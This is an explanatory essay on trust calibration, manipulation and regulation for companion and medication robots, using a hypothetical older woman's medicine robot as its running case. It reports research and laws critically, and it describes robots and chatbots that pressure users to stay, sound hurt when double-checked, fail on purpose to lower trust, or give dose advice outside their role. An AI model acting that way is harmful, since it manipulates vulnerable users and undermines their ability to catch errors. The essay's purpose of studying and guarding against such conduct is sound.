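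*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested sparse and rich feedback, each in visual and audio form, from a robot that shared control with its user. In a sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52, while the other three kinds had no significant effect. In a shelving task, none of the four had a significant effect. More information therefore didn't reliably increase trust. The comparison also didn't measure whether the robot deserved the added trust. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that explanations should aim to match trust to the robot's real abilities.

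A display can't help people who don't notice or understand it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) checked for this in an online study with 101 people. Before watching a robot attempt a task, participants had to identify the success rate it had estimated for itself. They also rated whether they trusted the robot to do the task alone and whether they would be comfortable with it doing so in their own home. A maker could ask users of a medicine robot the same questions.

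Pagliarani and colleagues also propose "capability onboarding", in which users experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. On the first day, the woman might ask the robot about a dose and hear it decline to answer. They contrast this approach with partially automated cars, whose drivers learn the system's limits by watching it fail during their first few drives.

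Such a lesson might not last. In Ullrich and colleagues' cat-feeding study, a week of successes largely erased the effect of a bad demonstration. But that robot later succeeded at the same task it had failed in the demonstration, so people had good reason to change their minds. A robot that always declines questions about doses would never build up a record of correct answers to undo the lesson.

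### Lowering trust on purpose

Researchers call deliberate attempts to reduce overtrust "trust dampening". *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes the basic procedure. The robot compares its actual chance of success with the user's estimate. If the estimate is too high, the robot tries to dampen trust, and if it is too low, the robot tries to repair trust. It can use spoken, visual or physical cues for either. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* lists openness about limitations and confidence scores as ways to dampen trust. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment on building, dampening, violating and repairing trust within a single interaction, and notes that little was known about how to do this in practice.

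If the woman hadn't opened the pharmacist's list for six weeks, the robot could remind her that it might have missed a change in her prescription and suggest going through the list together. But the robot would have to monitor whether she opened the list, which her data boundary might forbid. A fixed monthly check wouldn't require this monitoring.

A robot could also lower trust by failing on purpose, as Chen and colleagues' planner did with bottles in simulation. With medicines this would be reckless, because a deliberately wrong reminder could cause a double dose and would teach the woman to doubt a function that works well. It seems better for the robot to tell her that one of the week's appointment reminders will be wrong and ask her to find it. This would give her practice in checking without deceiving her or involving her medicines.

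She might also find the exercise irritating. Andriella and colleagues list as an open question how a robot can add friction, or show that it is fallible, without becoming less usable.

### A second source for advice that matters

Some advice is too important to depend on how much the user trusts the robot. In the earlier calculation, a robot made 20 errors in 1,000 pieces of advice, and a careful user missed 4 of them. If a pharmacist checked all the advice and caught 90% of the errors the user missed, an average of 0.4 would get through. No pharmacist will check 1,000 pieces of advice, but if only 10 would change a medicine, she could check those.

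This works even if the user checks nothing herself. All 20 errors would then reach the pharmacist, who would miss 2. But the pharmacist has to work from the original prescription, because a summary written by the robot could contain the same mistake. *Knowledge Isn't Power* warns that putting a human in the loop is too simple a solution to overreliance, and cites a study in which people tended to conform to the first opinion they heard. It would therefore be sensible to ask the pharmacist for the correct dose before showing her the robot's suggestion.

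Checking with a second source also causes delays, so the robot needs a default for evenings when nobody answers. The obvious one is to follow the prescription as written and provide a number to ring if something seems urgent. *ComBodied Agents* likewise proposes that an agent refer high-risk situations to a clinician, a carer or the emergency services.

### Why disclosure may fail

Confidence displays and warnings give the user information and leave her to act on it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that knowing how a social robot works does not remove its influence. In medicine and research, informed consent requires people to understand and absorb the relevant information, so handing them a leaflet isn't enough. Informed consent is harder to achieve with social robots because their faces, voices and movements trigger reactions that people have to living things from infancy. These reactions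 may persist even when people know the robot is a machine, just as viewers form bonds with film characters they know aren't real.

The paper cites an experiment in which a robot gave people a series of menial tasks. They knew they could quit at any time, but when they tried to, the robot prodded them to continue, and almost half gave in to the social pressure. Some made allowances for the machine, saying they obeyed because they believed that robots couldn't respond to anything new.

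This shows that people may not use a freedom they know they have. It's weaker evidence that information makes no difference, because knowing you can leave isn't the same as knowing how a robot applies pressure. Other studies support a more modest claim, that disclosure seems to change what people believe about a robot more easily than what they do. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an explanation changed whom viewers blamed more than whom they followed, and the two people most attached to Pepper still accepted its pretence after learning about it.

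Consent is also weak when the user has no real alternative. *Knowledge Isn't Power* discusses contracts that a family must accept in full to get the robot. If the woman can't live at home without reminders, her signature is little evidence that she agrees to the camera.

The paper still recommends telling users as much as possible, and it also sets two design goals. The first is congruence, which means that what people think a robot can do should match what it can do, so a robot with no medical knowledge shouldn't sound like a doctor. The second is autonomy, which means above all that a robot shouldn't interfere with a person's decision whether to use it.

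In its discussion of congruence, *Knowledge Isn't Power* cites the ethicist John Danaher's distinction between robots that seem to have abilities they lack and robots that hide abilities they have. Danaher considers hiding worse. For example, a robot that turns its painted eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording betrays people who then let their guard down. The paper argues that pretended abilities can also do harm, because they lead people to trust the robot too much. In the case of the woman's tablets, a robot that acts like a doctor would probably be more dangerous than one with a hidden camera.

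If users can't fully protect themselves, the company that makes the robot has some duty to protect them. The paper compares makers of social robots to bars, which have a legal duty to look after drunk customers because they profit from a product that weakens their customers' judgement.

### Closeness without pretence

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companions, including robots, respond supportively when users are busy or want to stop. The paper calls its recommendations preliminary and presents its links between companions' traits and harms as hypotheses for others to test.

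It's easy to write a goodbye that doesn't make the user feel guilty. When a user leaves to have lunch with her daughter, the robot can wish her a good time without asking when she'll be back. De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot experiment covered only one conversation, so it doesn't show whether hearing plain goodbyes for a year would make people less dependent.

Some users worry about a companion even when they aren't saying goodbye. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who began to wonder what would happen to the chatbot if they could no longer talk to it, and who then stayed away for about a day because it was hard to face. They suggest that companions reassure people with honest statements such as "I don't experience distress when offline." The medicine robot could say this the first time the woman apologises for leaving it alone.

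Knox and colleagues also want companions to encourage time with friends and family, and to work with several people at once so that they don't compete with human company. ElliQ, for example, helps older people exchange messages and video calls with relatives. If the medicine robot offered to set up a weekly call with the woman's daughter, the woman would get some company and her daughter could look over the tablets. Users with nobody to call might find the offer painful, so they should be able to turn it off.

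### Fading help and planned endings

A reliable robot can leave its user less able to manage without it. Andriella and colleagues point out that common measures of success hide this problem, because a user who hands over more decisions looks compliant and efficient. They would also measure her confidence and how well she keeps her skills over time.

Suppose the medicine robot names each tablet for the first few weeks, then starts asking the woman which one is due. Once a month she fills her pill organiser from the prescription without help, and if she makes mistakes, the robot gives more support again. This would preserve her skills and show whether she could still catch an error. *ComBodied Agents* similarly proposes that an agent may take over routine, low-risk tasks almost completely, but may need to give explanations and temporary support where health or learning is at stake. Unlike Losey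 and Sadigh's virtual robot, the medicine robot can be open about holding back help.

Gradually reducing help would be wrong for someone whose memory is getting worse, because she will need more support over time. A monthly test might only remind her of what she is losing.

Keeping some skills also prepares a user for when the robot stops working. Knox and colleagues want companies to publish a plan for this when they launch a product. A company could take out insurance to keep the necessary services running, or make a binding commitment to release the code or hand the service to another organisation. For the medicine robot, a good plan would include an up-to-date printed schedule, several weeks of using it alongside the robot, and notice to the pharmacy.

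Users who become attached to a robot may also need help separating from it. Owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies for early Aibo robot dogs after repair service ended, and Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could gradually become more independent or come to prefer longer periods of downtime. They also mention some Tamagotchi virtual pets that grow up, find a partner and leave instead of dying.

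A happy departure might spare users some guilt, but it doesn't fit well with honesty. A robot that says it wants to go travelling is pretending to have wishes, and Knox and colleagues also want companions to be open about being computers. Someone who knows it's a story may enjoy it, but a person with dementia might believe the robot has left her.

Providers should also erase a user's data when that person stops using the robot. Andriella and colleagues warn that if a provider gives the robot to someone else without resetting it, assumptions that fitted the first user will shape how it treats the next one.

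### When restraint does harm

Removing a robot's warmth could make it less useful, given the earlier results with Misty and Paro. Research on chatbots is mixed. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but Kirk and colleagues detected no such benefit in a month-long trial. The evidence for short-term comfort is therefore stronger than the evidence for lasting benefits.

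If a friendly voice gets someone to take heart tablets she would otherwise skip, making the voice colder could damage her health. The medicine robot could stay warm in greetings and routine reminders and use plain, approved wording for anything about changing a medicine. This fixed wording would also avoid the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in language models trained to sound warm.

Warnings also have drawbacks. If the robot told the woman twice a day that it might be wrong, she would probably stop paying attention to the warning. Someone with dementia might hear each warning as new and become anxious about tablets they should take. It seems better to warn only when the advice changes or a check is due, and to send detailed warnings to a carer if they would distress the user.

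Refusing users closeness with a robot can be paternalistic. Andriella and colleagues report that some older adults find it infantilising when others impose a companion robot on them, but warn against putting a user's inferred needs above her stated wishes. If a widow understands that her robot has no feelings and still wants it to wish her goodnight affectionately, overruling her would need a strong reason. Andriella and colleagues would restrict emotional appeals unless users or other key people explicitly allow them, which would let her choose the affectionate goodnight.

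But what a user wants now may conflict with what she wants in the long run. Knox and colleagues compare meeting the immediate want to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. The robot's maker could ask the widow at a calm moment how affectionate the robot should be, and ask again every few months. She could choose terms of endearment, but the robot would still never claim to suffer when she leaves.

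A robot that lowers a user's trust is influencing her, even if it does so honestly. By Andriella and colleagues' standard, influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves her free to make an informed refusal. An open reminder of the robot's limits can meet this standard. A staged failure does not, because it isn't transparent, even if it brings her trust to the right level. Someone also has to decide what the right level is, and a company worried about lawsuits might set it so low that the user ignores good reminders.

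These decisions become harder if her memory declines. Andriella and colleagues illustrate their framework with a proposed robot that gives cognitive training to older adults with mild cognitive impairment. The robot adapts only how hard the exercises are, how often it gives reminders and how it encourages people. Users can override its recommendations or pause the adaptation, and therapists regularly check its model of each user for mistakes. Developers, clinicians and carers each have defined responsibilities.

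The woman could make a similar arrangement while she still understands the choices, and name the people who may change her settings later. Her daughter might reasonably allow more affection or more reminders as her mother's needs change, but shouldn't be able to let the robot advise on doses just because the evening phone calls have become a burden.

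## Tests, standards and laws

A maker could build all of these limits into a robot and still not know whether users were checking its advice less each month. Finding out requires repeatedly measuring how people respond to the robot's advice, including advice that is wrong.

### Measuring reliance over months

If the woman rates her trust in the medicine robot at 6 out of 7, the rating doesn't show whether the robot deserves a 6 or whether she would notice a mistake. An earlier rating of 4 wouldn't answer either question, because her trust might have risen with good reason if the robot had been right all year. Trust ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour, since the visitors who rated a faulty robot as untrustworthy still obeyed it.

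A test of users' trust in a robot needs to measure both the share of wrong advice they catch and the share of correct advice they accept. Counting only how often they follow the robot isn't enough, because users with excellent judgement and users with none will both follow correct advice and differ only when the advice is wrong. If both shares rise, users are getting better at telling good advice from bad. If they accept more advice of both kinds, they have become more compliant, and if they reject more of both, they are moving towards undertrust.

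A six-month test could work like this. Researchers recruit 100 people and randomly give half of them a robot that sounds hurt whenever they double-check it. The other half get a plain version. Each month, both versions give every user 40 pieces of harmless advice, such as which day the bins go out or when a television programme starts, and four of the 40 are wrong on purpose. A printed calendar and a TV guide in the kitchen have the right answers. A user catches an error by correcting the robot or by looking up the answer before acting. With invented figures, the results might be:

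| | Plain robot, month 1 | Plain robot, month 6 | Hurt-sounding robot, month 1 | Hurt-sounding robot, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Correct advice accepted | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) | 1,674 of 1,800 (93%) | 1,620 of 1,800 (90%) | 1,710 of 1,800 (95%) |
| Average trust rating (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

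Trust ratings rise by almost the same amount in both groups, so a questionnaire would not detect the problem. By the sixth month, the share of errors that users catch has fallen by 10 percentage points with the plain robot and 40 points with the hurt-sounding one. A 10-point drop could happen with any familiar device, so the extra 30 points are the estimated effect of the hurt tone. Both robots give equally good advice, so the tone changes how much people rely on the robot without giving them any evidence about its accuracy.

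The 40-point fall would be hard to interpret without the plain robot for comparison, because it could have causes other than manipulation. The people with the imaginary cat also checked less as the weeks went by, even though nobody was manipulating them, and some older participants' memories might get worse during the six months.

The test can assess a robot but not an individual user, because each person sees only four errors a month and missing one changes the score by 25 points. The 200 errors in each group are also spread across only 50 people, some of whom will catch nearly everything, so the result is less precise than 200 independent observations would be.

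Someone who catches a planted error may also check more carefully from then on, so the test probably underestimates how much less people would check a robot that seemed perfect. And people who don't check what the robot says about bin days may still check what it says about tablets. To test this, researchers could ask users to sort dummy tablets under supervision, without swallowing any, at the start and end of the study. One of the robot's instructions would contradict a printed prescription.

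Deliberate errors about medicines, money, food allergies or real appointments would be unethical, and even a wrong weather forecast could send someone out onto ice. Participants must agree beforehand to receive some wrong advice, which will make both groups more wary. People with advanced dementia may be unable to agree, or may blame themselves for the robot's mistakes. For them, researchers could count only the robot's unplanned errors.

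Giving 50 people a manipulative robot for six months is harder to justify. If a robot already on sale sounds hurt, researchers could instead remove that feature for half of its existing users. They should stop the study early if users begin to miss far more of the robot's errors, and explain the results to everyone at the end. Otherwise, participants might keep the overtrust that the study caused.

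The results would also go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that proposes six levels of trustworthiness for robots, argues that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a significant change. If the maker replaced the robot's language model in the seventh month, the six-month result might no longer apply. The survey's levels grade a robot's performance and safety, but not whether its users' trust matches its performance.

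### Tests of companion behaviour in text

Existing tests of companion behaviour mostly examine what a language model writes. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one such test, *INTIMA*, from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI companions. They identified about 30 themes in the posts, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people, and had three language models write messages a user might send on each theme. The final test has 368 messages.

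Kaffee and colleagues sent each message once to four models and had another model, Qwen-3, rate the replies. The companionship-reinforcing traits are agreeing too readily, claiming human feelings, trying to keep the user talking, and suggesting that the AI is better than people. The boundary-maintaining traits are directing the user to other people, admitting that the AI can't replace a professional, mentioning its limits as a program, and declining a human role. A reply can have both kinds of trait. When a user wrote that only the AI truly understood them, OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was "always ready to listen" but also that the user deserved support from people around them.

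All four models showed more reinforcing traits than boundary-maintaining ones. The imbalance was largest for Google's Gemma-3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4. Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to decline a human role when users expressed love or friendship. But when users disclosed vulnerabilities such as grief or anxiety, Claude set as few boundaries as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that the models' boundaries weakened when users were most vulnerable. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

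A high reinforcing score doesn't prove harm either. The test counts follow-up questions as a way of keeping users talking, but a good robot should ask one if the woman says she feels dizzy. The researchers also didn't test whether people who receive reinforcing replies become more dependent.

The test also sends each message without any earlier conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of earlier conversation in *Beyond Small Talk*. They had a language model play users who revealed either more or less about themselves over a conversation, and then sent the same messages after different histories. Across four models and 26 measures of behaviour, including INTIMA's, 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) showed a significant difference. The clearest differences were in whether a model accepted or challenged the user's account.

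In another comparison, simulated users confided something painful and then returned to everyday topics. Of 38 measurable effects on the models' replies, 30 were still detectable four messages later, though the typical effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one example, a user mentioned panic attacks and later only needed to find the instructions for a project. The model advised them what to do if the search caused another attack.

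Some users might find this attentive and others intrusive, but Kwok and colleagues didn't ask any users. Three of the four models in this part of the study were also on the panel that rated the replies, so the panel was partly rating its own members' replies. Still, the results suggest that a medicine robot could pass a test of single messages but behave differently after the woman had confided in it for an hour.

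A text test also misses much of what a robot does. "Are you going already?" may sound harmless in a transcript but feel different from a robot that has followed its user to the door. Transcripts don't show a drooping head, and a test that waits for the user's message can't measure how often a robot starts conversations. A maker could rate a month of real conversations, with users' permission, and compare the ratings with the results of the six-month test to see whether users who hear more reinforcing replies also miss more errors, which matters more than how a reply is labeled.

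### Standards for robots

Robot standards cover collisions more thoroughly than influence over users. ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for robots that assist or care for people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering service robots in personal and professional settings, with an emphasis on reliable sensors, handling uncertainty and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. The standard applies to physical robots and counts a hazard whether or not anyone intended it. But it does not mainly address hazards such as a user gradually losing the habit of checking whether the robot is right.

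BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, fits the problem better. The hazards it lists include deception, whether intentional or not, and addiction to robots, so it could cover slow, unintended harm. However, the guide helps makers assess ethical risks and doesn't set a pass-or-fail limit for robots.

IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard on "emulated empathy", covers systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotions, with or without a body, so it would be relevant to a robot that sounds pleased to see its user. It belongs to the IEEE's 7000 series of ethics standards. Perlo and colleagues point out that these standards are voluntary, which limits their effect. A care provider could give them more force by buying only robots that comply.

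### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of influence since 2 February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort a person's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

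Both bans cover AI in robots as well as on screens. They apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so nobody has to prove that the company wanted to hurt anyone. Harm that accumulates over time can also count, according to the Act's preamble. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, because a robot might learn a manipulative habit in training that nobody chose. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, learned techniques can fall under the ban. But neither ban would apply if months of good reminders led the woman to trust the robot too much, because no technique would have manipulated her.

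Most requirements of the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, apply from 20 January 2027. The regulation covers many robots but exempts household appliances and information technology equipment that fall under the EU's other electrical rules, so it may not cover a tabletop companion robot. It is more likely to cover a wheeled robot with an arm.

The regulation requires makers to reduce the psychological stress that a machine causes its operator, including stress from sharing a space with it. This could cover an assistive robot that frightens its user by moving unpredictably. The requirement is poorly suited to trust manipulation, because a user who trusts a robot too much may feel no stress. The regulation can apply to slow and unintended harm, but only if the harm involves stress or another hazard that it covers.

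Perlo and colleagues quote another provision that might help more, under which a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". If the maker defined the medicine robot's task as reading out a schedule, advice about half a tablet would be outside it. But the provision was probably not written with conversation in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a spoken sentence is an action.

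### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules deal most directly with emotional dependence. Five government bodies issued the measures in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026), they cover AI services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service and question-answering tools are exempt if they don't provide this kind of interaction.

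The measures don't exempt services that speak through a robot, so they probably cover a companion robot that chats with its user, but probably not one that only reads out medicine times. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, so a foreign company that runs a robot's conversations from abroad might not have to follow them.

Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Neither ban explicitly requires intent, and dependence can build up slowly. Article 10 is narrower and only bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent. A company whose robot had one of these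 effects could still argue that it never had that goal.

Other articles set practical duties. A provider must:

- warn users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to AI;
- remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use;
- stop when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation to keep them;
- give older users guidance on healthy use and prominent safety warnings;
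- give notice before ending the service.

The rule on leaving would cover many of the manipulative goodbyes that chatbots use. The two-hour reminder is less useful for the medicine robot, because someone who talks to the robot for ten minutes each morning and evening would never hear the reminder. Providers must also assess safety before launching a service, including how long people use it and how it protects older users. The required assessment doesn't explicitly include whether users can still catch the service's errors.

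The fines are small compared with the EU's. A serious breach can cost up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would probably worry a large company more.

In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue that no single rule fully covers an elder-care companion robot with a realistic face. Such a robot combines emotional conversation, a humanlike identity and physical movement, so several sets of rules could apply at once. Separate rules on AI ethics may also require an outside expert review before anyone develops a companion robot that strongly affects people's emotions. 段 and colleagues suggest that text or voice alone may leave users freer to imagine a caring person, and they don't assume that a body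 makes emotional manipulation worse. In their view, a robot does add the dangers of collisions and constant recording.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. The definition doesn't require a screen, and it exempts standalone voice assistants only if they don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke an emotional response. A robot like ElliQ would therefore probably count, while a talking pill dispenser probably wouldn't.

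According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the definition in New York's law differs slightly from California's by mentioning a chatbot's ability to remember past conversations and to start talking unprompted. Many companion robots do both.

Under the California law, an operator must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Children get extra protection, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals and protocols.

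None of these duties concerns emotional dependence or gradual manipulation in adults. The woman knows her robot is a machine, so the operator may not have to tell her. A user injured by a violation of the act can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But advice to take half a tablet doesn't break any of the act's rules, so the woman would have to sue under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

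California added rules on companion chatbots in 2026, mainly to protect children. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that bans companion chatbots from simulating romantic interest with children and requires some parental controls. He also signed a bill on companion chatbots in toys on 10 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). State lawmakers are therefore paying attention to chatbots in physical products, but this bill covers toys, not robots for older adults.

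### The medicine robot under these rules

Three situations with the medicine robot show the limits of the rules. In the first, the robot suggests that the woman take half a tablet, after months of good reminders. In the second, it pleads with her not to go out. In the third, it behaves well, but she stops checking it.

| Rule | Suggests half a tablet | Pleads with her not to leave | She stops checking |
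|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if it manipulates her or exploits a vulnerability, and serious harm is likely | Only if serious harm is likely | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless it causes stress | No |
| China's measures | Perhaps, if it manipulates her | Yes, if she has asked to end the conversation | No, unless she also shows signs of dependence |
| California's chatbot law | No | No | No |

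The suggestion about half a tablet may be a simple error, which most of these rules don't treat as manipulation. Medical law could cover it instead. China's measures require health services to follow the health authorities' rules as well, and in the EU a robot can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to advise on treatment. But the maker of this robot intended it only to give reminders, and its language model gave advice outside that role. A rule that depends on intended use may not apply unless the maker should have foreseen such advice.

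The last column shows the largest gap. Punishing a maker would be odd if it manipulated no one and users became less careful only because the robot worked well. Requiring makers to measure whether users still catch the robot's errors would make more sense than a ban. A maker that found users had stopped catching them could add a second check before anyone got hurt.

### Who answers for the harm

When a robot's advice leads someone to take the wrong tablet, several companies may have contributed, and each can blame the others. For example, a model supplier might release an update that makes its language model more likely to give medical advice. The robot's maker might install the update without retesting the robot's filter, and the care provider might have switched off the pharmacist's check because it slowed things down.

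Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer should still be at fault when new software runs on old hardware, and want lawmakers to settle such questions. In China, 段 and colleagues see no settled answer to who is responsible when a robot's own decision causes harm, or who should have the final say when people and robots share care work. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's measures for leaving the position of regulated companies unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which might distinguish the company that runs a robot service from the one that supplies its model. California's law applies to whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users, which could be the maker, the care provider or both.

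The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a robot can claim from the maker of the robot or of a defective component. They must show that the robot was defective and caused the injury, but they don't have to prove negligence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A care provider that switched off a safeguard might instead be liable for negligence under national law.

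In the United States, a company might argue that the robot's advice is protected speech. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case involving the chatbot company Character.AI, in which a federal court declined at an early stage to treat a language model's output as automatically protected. The court let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. By that reasoning, the woman's lawyers would have a better chance with a claim about the missing filter than with one about the robot's sentence on half a tablet.

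Perlo and colleagues explain that Britain's law on self-driving vehicles makes an authorised company legally responsible while a vehicle drives itself. A similar law for home robots could require one named company to compensate the user first and then recover its costs from the others. Perlo and colleagues caution that this approach was easier for cars because lawmakers could build on existing motoring law.

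Any claim will also depend on records. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that store what the sensors recorded, and if possible the robot's reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. Those minutes may explain a collision, but they would not show manipulation that builds up over months. Keeping every conversation would help the woman in court but destroy her privacy at home. A reasonable compromise would be to store only changes from the prescription, who approved them and which software version was running.

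### How strict the duties should be

Stricter duties are attractive because users can't protect themselves from an influence they don't notice. Perlo and colleagues find hardly any policy on people's attachment to robots in the US, the UK or the EU. They recommend that robots pass safety evaluations before going on sale, with tougher requirements for riskier uses. They also doubt that competition alone will make robots safe, because companies have strong reasons to ship products quickly. That doubt applies especially to trust manipulation, which buyers can't easily see when they compare robots.

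But a strict rule can keep a useful product off the market. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill to stop companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed it because it might in effect ban children from using conversational bots. The same objection would apply to a rule against any robot that could foreseeably make an adult dependent, since some people will become attached to almost anything that talks. Perlo and colleagues also warn that uncertain liability could deter companies from making helpful robots.

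Older people living alone could lose the most from such a rule. If a maker withdrew a good medication-reminder robot for fear of lawsuits, some users would miss doses. China's measures are meant to avoid this by explicitly encouraging companionship services for older people as well as restricting those services.

The strictest duties should therefore depend on what a robot can get a user to do. A robot that only chats could need an easy way to end conversations and a clear plan for shutting down the service. One that talks about medicines could also need a second check on any change to a dose, and evidence that users still catch its mistakes. These rules would still allow companies to sell affectionate robots, but would make it harder for the robots to give dangerous advice.

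A small company might not be able to pay for a six-month study with planted errors before selling its first robot, and no company could repeat the study before every software update. Regulators could accept a shorter test before launch, require the long one once enough people use the robot, and let several small makers share the cost. A security fix shouldn't have to wait for a six-month study, but a robot that gets a new language model for talking to people about their medicines should at least repeat the short test.
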